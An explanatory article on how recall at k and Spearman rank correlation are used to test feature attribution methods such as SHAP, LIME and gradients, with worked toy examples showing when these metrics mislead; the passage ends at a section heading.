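# Recall at k and Spearman rank correlation as tests of feature attributions, and when they mislead

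## Attribution rankings and the importances they are compared with

A machine-learning model takes in a set of features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction. A feature attribution method, or explainer, explains the model's output by giving each feature a score for its part in it. People want these scores when they have to answer for a model's decisions, as in lending and medicine, because the most accurate models tend to be too complicated to understand directly.

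Different explainers often give different accounts of the same prediction. One way to check them is to find a case with reference importances, which are scores already treated as correct, and compare each explainer's scores with those. The comparison is often between rankings. Recall at k is the share of the truly important features that appear among the k features the explainer scores highest. Spearman correlation measures how well the explainer's whole ranking matches the reference ranking. Researchers mostly use both to assess fidelity, the degree to which an attribution describes what the model actually does. Both calculations need a ranking and a reference, and producing each involves many choices.

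### From signed scores to a ranking

Consider a toy model, with fictitious weights, that rates a patient's risk of diabetes from four measurements:

risk = 0.03 × glucose + 0.10 × BMI + 0.02 × age − 0.01 × blood pressure − 6.7

An average patient, with glucose of 120, a body-mass index (BMI) of 32, an age of 30 and a blood pressure of 70, gets a risk score of exactly 0. A patient with glucose of 150, a BMI of 24, an age of 40 and a blood pressure of 90 scores 0.10, barely above average.

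SHAP, a widely used explainer, has a simple formula for linear models with independent features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives it as w(x − E[x]), the feature's weight times its value minus its average. Glucose gets 0.03 × 30 = +0.90, BMI gets 0.10 × (−8) = −0.80, age gets 0.02 × 10 = +0.20 and blood pressure gets −0.01 × 20 = −0.20. The four add up to 0.10. High glucose raised the predicted risk, and low BMI offset most of that increase.

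The explainer outputs only a list like this, with one signed number per feature. The usual first step in turning it into an attribution ranking is to drop the signs. Sorting the raw values would put BMI last, below age and blood pressure, even though BMI moved the score almost as much as glucose did. Sorting the absolute values puts glucose first and BMI second, followed by age and blood pressure, which are tied at 0.20.

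*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives tied features the average of the positions they occupy, which is 3.5 each for the tie here. Software that simply sorts a list may instead rank tied features by their column order in the data table, which then determines which one comes third. Some researchers also rescale the scores. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) divides each absolute score by the sum of the absolute scores for that prediction, which makes them add up to 1 without changing their ranks.

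Attributions are compared by rank because raw scores from different explainers are in different units, but ranking discards information. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 24 of them considered the values from different explainers not directly comparable. When comparing explanations, 21 considered the set of top features the most critical piece of information, typically looking at the first five to ten, and 18 also paid close attention to the order among those features. But 19 of the 25 also cared about the direction of a feature's effect, which ranking by absolute value discards. Ranking also discards the size of the gaps between scores, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.80 and a drop from 0.80 to 0.20 both count as one place.

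### Five explainers

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), runs the model on many altered copies of the input. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and introduces the feature values one at a time, crediting each feature with the change it causes. That change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The scores sum to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. SHAP also needs a rule for what the model would output while some values are missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe two common rules, which fill in the missing values either without regard to the known values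 or conditionally on them. They note that the two rules agree only when the features are independent.

The plain gradient is the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature at a given input. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses its sign to show whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the prediction, and its absolute value to show by how much. The gradient can be zero even where the feature matters. In a two-input network from *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when both inputs move from 0 to −1, yet both gradients are zero at the new point.

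Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value, which gives a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero.

The last method leaves a feature out, refits the model on the same data and measures how much worse the predictions get. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposes it as leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. For each data point, the score is the absolute error of the refitted model minus the absolute error of the original.

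Three of these methods need nothing beyond the formula of the toy model, the patient's values and the averages:

| Feature | Patient's value (average) | Gradient | Gradient times input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 150 (120) | 0.03 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| BMI | 24 (32) | 0.10 | 2.4 | −0.80 |
| Age | 40 (30) | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Blood pressure | 90 (70) | −0.01 | −0.9 | −0.20 |

The gradient ranks BMI first and glucose second. Gradient times input reverses them and ranks blood pressure above age. SHAP gives the same top two as gradient times input, but ties blood pressure and age. The rankings differ because the methods measure different things, even though the model is known and the arithmetic is correct. The gradient measures the effect of a one-unit change in a feature. Gradient times input compares the patient with one whose features are all zero, including blood pressure, and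 SHAP compares the patient with the average patient.

The gradient's ranking also depends on the features' units. If the laboratory reported glucose in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, its weight would rise from 0.03 to about 0.54 and glucose would rank first, with no change in any prediction. To avoid this, researchers often standardise features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In the toy model, standardising also makes gradient times input identical to SHAP, because zero then represents the average patient.

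Here LIME's local line would be the model itself, so its scores would again be the weights, up to whatever scaling the software applies. LOCO needs the training data, and it scores a feature by comparing two fitted models, while the other four methods examine one. If glucose and BMI rise and fall together in the data, a model refitted without BMI can use glucose to make up for part of the loss.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) unifies 26 existing methods, including SHAP, LIME and LOCO, by showing that they all simulate removing features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they analyse, and how they summarise the effect. On this view, explainers often give different results because they define removal differently.

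With a less transparent model, explainers can disagree about the direction of a feature's effect as well as its rank. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran four explainers on a single positive prediction from a neural network trained on a diabetes dataset. BMI counted against diabetes according to SHAP but in favour of it according to Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

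### One prediction or the whole model

The scores for the toy patient are a local attribution because they concern one prediction. A global attribution describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Some methods have both versions. For example, LOCO's excess error at one data point is local, and the mean or median of that error over fresh data is global.

Local scores can also be averaged into a global ranking if their signs are removed first. In the toy model, every feature's average signed SHAP score is zero, because values above the mean cancel those below it. The usual remedy is to average the absolute scores, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) does in its bar charts of SHAP values. For a linear model with independent features, this average equals the absolute weight times the feature's average distance from its mean, so a feature with a large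 weight can still rank low if it hardly varies.

Katakam also averages scores across predictions, but first rescales each prediction's scores to sum to 1, which can change the order of the features. Suppose two features score 8 and 2 on one prediction, and 0.1 and 0.9 on another. The raw averages are 4.05 and 1.45, which puts the first feature ahead, but the rescaled averages are 0.45 and 0.55, which puts the second ahead. Rescaling weights every prediction equally, whereas raw averaging gives more weight to predictions with large scores.

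Neither average shows how much a feature matters to the prediction for a particular person. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that picks out a triangular region of a plane. Its two features are equally important over the whole dataset, but along two of the triangle's edges the prediction depends almost completely on one of them. Lundberg and colleagues found the same in a mortality-risk model fitted to 14,407 people and 79 features, where some medical measurements with low global importance were extremely important for a few individuals.

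A recall or a correlation can come from two different procedures. Ribeiro and colleagues calculate recall separately for each prediction and then average the results, but one could instead build a single global ranking and score it once. An explainer might score well on the global ranking and badly on individual predictions, because errors that differ between predictions can cancel when the attributions are averaged into one ranking.

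### Where the reference importances come from

Researchers usually take the reference from one of four places:

- A transparent model's own features or coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to use at most ten features for any prediction, and took those features as the gold set, meaning a reference that says which features matter without ordering them. The coefficients of a linear model supply an order as well.
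- The function that generated synthetic data. Katakam writes down a formula, draws artificial data from it, and derives each feature's importance from the formula.
- A population quantity. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use measures of how much a feature would improve the best possible predictions across the whole population, whatever any particular fitted model does with it.
- Another explainer. Krishna and colleagues measure how far pairs of explainers agree, without treating either as correct. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, describe an earlier benchmark that does go further and relies on the assumption that LIME's explanations are correct.

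These sources can contradict one another. A trained model need not follow the function that generated its data, for instance, as *OpenXAI* (2022) warns.

### Two explainers to compare

Suppose a model has eight features and everyone agrees on their reference importances: 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. These add up to 1, and the first three account for 0.80. Explainer A ranks the first three correctly and puts the other five in reverse order. Explainer B drops the most important feature to fourth place and keeps the others in order.

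| Feature | Reference importance | Reference rank | Rank from A | Rank from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Each explainer puts four features in the right place and four in the wrong one, so counting misplaced features does not show which is better. A loan officer who must give an applicant the three main reasons for a refusal would want A, because B's top three leave out the feature that accounts for 0.40 of the total importance. An engineer who wants to simplify the model by deleting its three weakest features would want B. Deleting B's bottom three removes 0.07 of the reference importance, while deleting A's bottom three removes 0.17 and leaves the least important feature in the model.

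## What recall at k counts and what it ignores

Recall at k compares the gold set, R, with T, the set of k features the explainer scores highest. It is the number of features in both sets, divided by the number in the gold set:

recall at k = |T ∩ R| / |R|

In the eight-feature example, let the gold set be features 1, 2 and 3, and k be 3. Explainer A's top three are those features, so its recall is 3/3, or 1.00. Explainer B's top three are features 2, 3 and 4, so its recall is 2/3, or 0.67.

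B would also get 0.67 if it had missed feature 3 instead of feature 1, although feature 1 is more than twice as important. A weighted version accounts for this by adding up the reference importances of the features in T and dividing by the largest total possible for any k features. A still gets 1.00. The importances of B's top three add up to 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.48 out of a possible 0.80, so B gets 0.60. An explainer that missed only feature 3, replacing it with feature 4, would get 0.91.

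### Precision, F1 and Jaccard overlap

Precision at k divides the same overlap by k instead of |R|, which gives the share of the explainer's list that is correct. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals 2|T ∩ R| / (k + |R|). All three measures are equal when k = |R| but can differ at other values of k. B's top five include the whole gold set and two other features, so at k = 5 its recall is 1.00, precision is 0.60 and F1 is 0.75.

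Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union, divides the number of features two sets share by the number that appear in either set. At k = 3, B's list and the gold set share two features out of the four that appear in either, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.50, compared with a recall of 0.67.

Papers use these names loosely. Katakam reports "top-k precision" with k equal to the number of informative features (six of 20 in one dataset), which makes it identical to recall. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a Python package for testing explanations of time series, has a similar measure called Relevance Rank Accuracy. It also includes the Pointing Game, which checks only the highest-scored point and so amounts to precision at 1. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use F1. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) is stricter, using "recall" when the components that really changed are known and "top-k agreement" when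 the reference is a full ranking cut off at k.

### Chance level and ceiling

A random ranking puts any given feature in the top k with probability k/n, where n is the number of features. On average, the top k then contains |R| × k/n of the |R| gold features, so the expected recall is k/n regardless of the size of the gold set. In the example, this chance level is 3/8, or about 0.38.

A chance-corrected score gives 0 to a random ranking, on average, and 1 to a perfect one:

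corrected recall = (recall − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

A's corrected score is 1.00 and B's is 0.47. A single random ranking can also score well above the random average by luck. Of the 56 possible sets of three features, 16 contain at least two of the gold features, so a random ranking would match or exceed B's score 29% of the time. A recall of 0.67 on one prediction is therefore weak evidence that an explainer works, but an average of 0.67 over hundreds of predictions would be much stronger evidence.

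Recall also has a ceiling of min(1, k/|R|), because a list of k features cannot contain more than k gold ones. With three gold features and k = 2, a perfect explainer gets 0.67. The correction above would lower that to 0.56, so when k is smaller than |R|, the ceiling should replace the 1 in its denominator.

A score can look misleadingly bad or good when it is reported without the chance level. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) doubled the number of features in three datasets by adding random ones, then counted how often at least one random feature reached an explainer's top five. For LIME, on a neural network trained on bank-marketing data, this happened 30.4% of the time, compared with the 98.9% they give for a random ranking. Recall at k also has a ceiling below 1 when the gold set contains more than k features. The bank-marketing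 dataset has six original features, so if all six formed the gold set, a top five with no random features would have perfect precision but a recall of only 0.83.

### Agreement between two explainers

Krishna and colleagues use closely related measures to compare explainers with each other. Feature agreement is the number of features that two top-k lists share, divided by k. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if its rank is the same in both lists, sign agreement only if its sign is the same, and signed rank agreement only if both are the same.

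For the diabetes patient, these measures range from 0 to 1. The gradient and SHAP both have glucose and BMI as their top two features, so feature agreement at k = 2 is 1.00. They rank the two in opposite orders, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0. They agree on the sign for glucose but not for BMI, so sign agreement is 0.50.

Feature agreement becomes recall at k if the reference's top k replaces one explainer's, because both sets then have k members. Rank agreement is much stricter. At k = 3, A scores 1.00 on it. B scores 0 because it ranks features 2 and 3 one place too high, even though they are in the right order.

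The other two measures, Spearman correlation and pairwise rank agreement, can be computed over all the features or a chosen subset. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explainers rank in the same order. A ranks 18 of the 28 pairs in the same order as the reference (0.64) and B ranks 25 (0.89), so B scores higher on this measure, although A scores higher on recall at 3.

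These measures also have different chance levels. Krishna and colleagues compared explainers on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with seven features, and set k to 5. Any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.60. Two random rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement but only 1/7, or 0.14, on rank agreement. The researchers found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures, but at least part of that gap comes from the different chance levels.

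### The LIME test of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues used recall to test whether LIME's explanations were faithful to the model. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 1,600 of 2,000 book reviews and 1,600 of 2,000 DVD reviews. The features were words, so the gold set for each review was the ten or fewer words that the classifier used.

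They explained every prediction on the 400 remaining reviews in each dataset, with k set to 10, and compared four methods:

- LIME, using 15,000 altered copies of each review.
- Parzen, the gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues, which approximates the classifier with a smooth function and takes the words with the largest absolute gradients.
- A greedy method, which removes the words that contribute most to the predicted class until the prediction changes or it has removed ten.
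- A random choice of ten words.

LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of classifier on both datasets. Greedy did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often leaves the prediction unchanged. Greedy could also stop before it had picked ten words, which would lower the highest recall it could reach. Ribeiro and colleagues attributed Parzen's low recall to the difficulty of approximating a classifier with so many features.

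The 90% was easier to reach than the ten-word limit suggests. In *How do you explain that?*, a student report, Maas (2020) reran the test with the original code and found that the gold sets contained only two or three words on average, and about 1.5 for decision trees. An explainer therefore had ten places for two or three words. Maas then relaxed the logistic regressions until their gold sets averaged 9.5 words for books and 9.8 for DVDs. Every explainer's recall fell on those models, Parzen's by more than 20% on books, but the explainers stayed in the same order. The original test had overstated how well LIME recovers a model's features, but its comparison of LIME with Parzen was still valid.

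Even a perfect score would not have shown how high an explainer ranked the gold words within the top k, or whether it gave them the right signs. An explainer that put the gold words in eighth, ninth and tenth place would get the same recall as one that put them first. Maas also tried an order-sensitive measure on the models with larger gold sets. On logistic regression, LIME fell below 80% on this measure, while SHAP stayed at 90% or more. Recall also ignores signs. If a classifier treats "dull" as evidence of a negative review, an explainer that lists it as evidence of a positive one still gets full credit.

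Recall also does not depend on the size of the scores, and a second test by Ribeiro and colleagues suggests how much size can matter. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and checked whether each explanation could show that a prediction depended on them. For LIME and Parzen, a simulated user subtracted the untrustworthy features' contributions and checked whether the prediction changed. Greedy provides no contributions, so the user rejected any prediction whose explanation listed an untrustworthy feature. On logistic regression for book reviews, F1 was 96.6% for LIME, 84.0% for Parzen and 53.7% for greedy. Parzen and greedy had similar recall on the sparse logistic regressions, but only Parzen's output included the sizes and signs needed for this task.

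The second test also covered models without a gold set, such as a random forest of 1,000 trees trained on averaged word vectors. The recall test works only when the model uses a few known features, so it could not include a model like that, and its results may not carry over to denser models. Krishna and colleagues found that explainers disagreed with one another at least as much on a neural network as on logistic regression, and they suggest that complex models are harder to explain accurately.

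### Choosing k

Recall at k gives full credit for a gold feature in place k and none for one in place k + 1, however close their scores are. The diabetes patient's age and blood pressure have equal SHAP values, but an explainer that estimates those values by sampling might return 0.201 for age and 0.199 for blood pressure. If the gold set is glucose, BMI and age, the explainer's recall at 3 is 1.00. If sampling noise reverses the two scores, recall drops to 0.67. Each gold feature that crosses the cutoff changes recall by 1/|R|, which is large when the gold set is small.

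The choice of k can also change which explainer scores higher. Suppose explainer C ranks the three gold features 1st, 2nd and 8th, while explainer D ranks them 3rd, 4th and 5th. C has the higher recall at k = 2 (0.67 against 0), but D has the higher recall at k = 5 (1.00 against 0.67).

When the reference is a full ranking, researchers may take its top k as the gold set, so a change in k alters both lists at once. For A and B, this gives quite different results from a gold set that stays the same:

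| k | Chance level | A, gold set 1–3 | B, gold set 1–3 | A, gold set is reference's top k | B, gold set is reference's top k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
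| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the gold set is always features 1 to 3, A leads at k = 3 and ties with B at every other k. If the gold set grows with k, A leads up to k = 3 and B leads from k = 4 to k = 7, so A would look better in a paper that reported only k = 3, and B would look better if the paper reported only k = 5. A's recall is slightly below chance from k = 5 to k = 7 because it ranks the five least important features in reverse order.

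Plotting recall for every k, with the chance level on the same graph, is safer because readers can see whether one explainer is ahead throughout or only at a convenient cutoff. Some researchers reduce the ranking to a single number that needs no cutoff, such as the area under the ROC curve, which *xaitimesynth* includes. This is the probability that a randomly chosen gold feature ranks above a randomly chosen other feature, so its chance level is 0.50. With features 1 to 3 as the gold set, A gets 1.00 and B gets 0.93, because B has only one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order, with feature 4 above feature 1. This measure avoids the jump at the cutoff, but it only slightly penalizes B for leaving the most important feature out of its top three.

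A fixed k is still useful because people often read only the top few features, as the data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues did. In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning improved a classifier that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. They looked at ten explanations at a time, each listing ten words, and marked words unrelated to the subject for deletion. The original classifier relied on words such as "Posting", from the messages' headers. A worker could delete "Posting" if it appeared anywhere in the ten-word list, but not if it was missing.

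For a task like that, recall at 10 measures what matters, while comparing whole rankings would also count the order of thousands of words that the workers never saw. Researchers can base k on the number of features displayed and so choose it before they see the results. If they also publish the full curve of recall against k, people who use shorter or longer lists can look up the recall for their own k.

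## What Spearman correlation measures and what it ignores

An engineer who deletes features from the bottom of a ranking needs the whole order to be right, not only the top few places. Spearman correlation measures that. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904, and the definition in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman rho metric* is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line, computed on ranks instead of the original values. If R is a feature's reference rank, S is its rank from the explainer, and R̄ and S̄ are the average ranks, then

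ρ = Σ(R − R̄)(S − S̄) / √(Σ(R − R̄)² × Σ(S − S̄)²)

Identical orders score 1 and exactly opposite orders score −1.

When there are no ties, each ranking contains the whole numbers from 1 to n once, so both sums under the root equal n(n² − 1)/12. The formula then simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. For the two explainers in the running example, the squared differences are:

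| Feature | Reference importance | d² for A | d² for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 40 | 12 |

With eight features, n(n² − 1) is 504. A scores 1 − 240/504 = 0.524 and B scores 1 − 72/504 = 0.857.

The shortcut is wrong when there are ties. Tied features normally get midranks, the average of the positions they occupy, and MathWorld's *Spearman Rank Correlation Coefficient* still uses the Pearson formula as the definition in that case. For the diabetes patient, the gradient ranks glucose, BMI, age and blood pressure 2, 1, 3 and 4 by absolute value, while SHAP ranks them 1, 2, 3.5 and 3.5. The Pearson formula gives 0.74 and the shortcut gives 0.75. Software that breaks the tie by column order would cause a larger error,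 giving 0.80 if age comes first in the data table and 0.60 if blood pressure does.

### Why the verdict on A and B reverses

A scores higher than B on recall at 3 (1.00 against 0.67), but B scores higher on Spearman correlation. A's mistakes are all below the cutoff, so they don't affect recall at 3. Every misplaced feature lowers Spearman correlation by an amount that depends on how far it is from its correct rank, wherever it is in the list.

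Swapping two features that are L places apart in an otherwise correct ranking adds 2L² to the sum of squared rank differences, whether they are at the top or the bottom. Similarly, B's error of ranking feature 1 three places too low adds 12 to the sum, and ranking feature 5 three places too low would also add 12, although feature 1 is eight times as important. A's reversal of the last five features adds 40, more than three times as much as B's error, although those five features together hold only 0.20 of the importance, half as much as feature 1.

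Because the differences are squared, one large rank error also lowers the score more than several small ones. An explainer that swapped features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8 would give every feature the wrong rank and still score 0.905, higher than B.

In a longer list, an error at the top lowers Spearman correlation even less. With 20 features, an explainer that made only B's mistake would have a Spearman correlation of 0.991, but its recall at 3 would still be 0.67.

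The order of the least important features can also dominate the score. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives a toy example with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One explainer scores "great" at 1.00 and the other at 0.80. Both score the remaining six words between 0.01 and 0.06, but in opposite orders. A reader would take the two explanations to agree, yet their Spearman correlation is −0.25, while the Pearson correlation of the raw scores is 0.99.

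The two measures can also rank explainers differently in real benchmarks. On a synthetic task with five informative features out of 20, Katakam found that AGOP-IxG, a gradient-based explainer that the same paper introduces, scored higher than LIME on Spearman correlation (0.707 to 0.696), while LIME scored higher on top-k precision (0.915 to 0.895). Both gaps are smaller than the variation between the four runs, so neither explainer has a clear lead, but if a paper reported only one measure, the apparent winner would depend on which one it reported.

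We can focus on the top features by computing the correlation over a chosen set, as Krishna and colleagues allow in their definition. Over features 1 to 3, A scores 1.00 and B scores −0.50, because B puts the most important of the three last. But three features provide very little evidence, since a random order would score 1.00 one time in six.

### Sizes and signs

Spearman correlation compares only ranks, so it treats importances of 0.99 and 0.01 the same as 0.51 and 0.49. An explainer that reverses the pair scores −1 in both cases, although reversing 0.99 and 0.01 is a serious error and reversing 0.51 and 0.49 might be sampling noise. An explainer that reports 0.51 and 0.49 when the reference is 0.99 and 0.01 scores a perfect 1.

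Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, ranked the regions of each image by attribution and took each region's median rank across all the images. They used Pearson correlation on these medians because Spearman correlation would have ranked them again and discarded the distances between them. Regions with median ranks of 39.5 and 40.5 are almost tied, for example, while regions at 10 and 80 are far apart. Spearman correlation showed similar trends but was slightly less stable when regions were nearly tied.

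Ranking features by absolute value instead of signed value can greatly change the Spearman correlation. For the diabetes patient, the correlation between the gradient and SHAP is 0.74 with absolute values and −0.20 with signed values. Most of the difference comes from BMI, which has the largest positive gradient and the most negative SHAP score.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows the same effect in image classifiers. It replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new explanation with the original. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, which had not changed, so bright pixels could keep large scores even after the weights were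 random. A high correlation between absolute scores can therefore come from the input rather than the model.

A low correlation in this test does not show that an explainer is good either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that the expected Spearman correlation is lowest when the two sets of ranks are unrelated, as long as they do not tend to run in opposite directions. An explainer that returned pure noise would therefore get the best possible result.

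### Chance scores and undefined scores

A random ranking has an expected Spearman correlation of 0, whatever the number of features. Its standard deviation is 1/√(n − 1) for n features, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation*. That is 0.38 for eight features, 0.23 for 20 and 0.10 for 100, so a random ranking could easily score 0.4 on one prediction with eight features, but would very rarely do so with 100.

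For small lists, the probabilities can be counted exactly. With eight features, a random ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.857 or more about 0.5% of the time, according to the table *Probabilities of the Spearman Correlation*. B's Spearman correlation is therefore unlikely to arise by chance, while a random ranking would match its recall at 3 in 29% of cases. A random ranking would match A's Spearman correlation in about 10% of cases, but its perfect recall in only 1 of 56.

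Averaging Spearman correlations over many predictions reduces the spread only if the errors are independent. If an explainer gives every prediction the same arbitrary ranking, and the reference order hardly changes either, the correlations will all be nearly the same. A ranking that matches the reference by chance on one prediction will then also score well on average.

The formula also assumes that neighbouring features are unrelated, which is often untrue of time steps or pixels. MathWorld describes a 2026 proof by Xie and Zhu about independent random walks, which are sequences that drift up and down by random steps. As the walks get longer, the variance of the Spearman correlation between two such walks settles at about 0.222, a standard deviation of 0.47. For 1,000 time steps, 1/√(n − 1) would give a standard deviation of only 0.03. Attributions that drift smoothly over time could also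 have a high correlation with a reference by chance.

If an explainer gives every feature the same score, all the ranks are equal, so the denominator is zero and the correlation is undefined. SciPy, a Python library, returns "not a number" with a warning. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested an elastic net, a linear model that can shrink all its weights to zero, on data where the outcome depended only on products of features. When they scored the features by leaving each one out, the rank correlation was undefined in 288 of 600 runs, and in 262 of those every feature had a score of zero. Their average covers only the other 312 runs, so it leaves out many of the model's worst failures. Researchers could include the undefined runs by counting each as 0, the correlation expected from a random ranking, but they would need to report doing so. Ties in the reference cause a milder problem, since they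 can keep even a correct explainer's correlation below 1.

### Three ways to average

With more than one prediction, there are at least three ways to get a single Spearman correlation. Suppose an explainer scores three features for two predictions:

| Feature | Prediction 1: reference | Prediction 1: explainer | Prediction 2: reference | Prediction 2: explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
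| Y | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

- **Average the correlations.** The explainer scores 1 on the first prediction and −1 on the second, for a mean of 0.
- **Correlate the averages.** The reference averages are 3.15, 2.10 and 1.05, and the explainer's are 3.05, 2.10 and 1.15. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1.
- **Pool the scores.** Ranking all six reference scores together, and all six explainer scores together, gives a correlation of 0.77.

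The second calculation hides the failure on prediction 2 because the scores there are small. Pooling gives the explainer credit for assigning larger scores to the first prediction than to the second. If the explainer had reversed the order on both predictions, the other two calculations would each give −1, but the pooled correlation would still be 0.54.

Achara and colleagues rank features within each image before combining the ranks. In this example, that would give every feature the same median rank from the explainer, 2, so the correlation would be undefined.

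Researchers who compare automatic ratings of generated text with human ratings face the same choice. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) combined four ways of grouping the scores with three correlation coefficients. Any two of the 12 combinations ranked the automatic ratings differently, and they disagreed more when the grouping differed. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes the trade-off for Pearson correlation on translations. Separate correlations for each source text are very noisy because each typically covers fewer than 30 translations. Pooling compares translations of different texts, which are not strictly comparable.

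The mean of the separate correlations suits explanations of individual predictions best, and Katakam uses it, as do Krishna and colleagues. Katakam calls the averaged global ranking "a coarser and different quantity". But the mean can hide variation among the correlations, as the 0 in the example does, so a plot of all of them is more informative. When Krishna and colleagues compared explainers on a neural network trained on COMPAS, the correlation was negative for multiple defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers. With only seven features, some of those negative values could be due to chance.

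Spearman correlation can also compare a local reference with a global ranking. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares both local and global SHAP scores for features inside a language model with the measured effect of switching each feature off in a given sentence. Switching off an inactive feature has no effect, but its global score can still be high. According to the paper, a lower correlation for the global scores therefore partly reflects which features are active, and does not prove that local SHAP ranks the active ones better.

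### The case for Spearman correlation

Unlike recall at k, Spearman correlation needs no cutoff, so a researcher cannot choose a k that favours one explainer. It also uses the order of features within the top group, which recall at k ignores.

Spearman correlation does not need a common scale or a linear relationship. If all the reference importances are positive, an explainer that returned their squares would score exactly 1, because squaring positive numbers keeps their order. This suits explainers whose scores are in different units. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses rank correlations, partly because they do not depend on scale, to measure how much explanations change after small changes to the input.

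*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) tested whether language models' stated explanations match the attributions for their answers, and compared Spearman correlation with cosine similarity, which uses the sizes of the scores. Spearman correlation varied more between explanations of the same answer, and the paper concludes that it is better at detecting differences. The greater variation is an advantage only if it reflects real differences, since noise in the lower ranks would also increase it.

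Multiplying all of an explainer's scores by the same positive number doesn't affect the Spearman correlation, but changing the units of a single feature can. Doubling all the gradients for the diabetes patient would leave their correlation with SHAP at 0.74. Switching only glucose to millimoles per litre would put it first in the gradient's ranking and raise the correlation to 0.95.

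## Which importances should serve as the reference

A high recall at k or Spearman correlation shows that an explainer's ranking matches the reference importances. Researchers usually want to conclude more than that, namely that the explainer is faithful to the model. The conclusion follows only if two premises hold:

1. The match is too close to be luck.
2. The reference correctly describes what this model does with this input.

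The chance level helps to test the first premise. The second depends on where the reference came from, so it can't be tested using the two rankings alone. To conclude from a low score that an explainer is wrong, we must also assume that the explainer and the reference measure the same quantity.

### A linear model's coefficients

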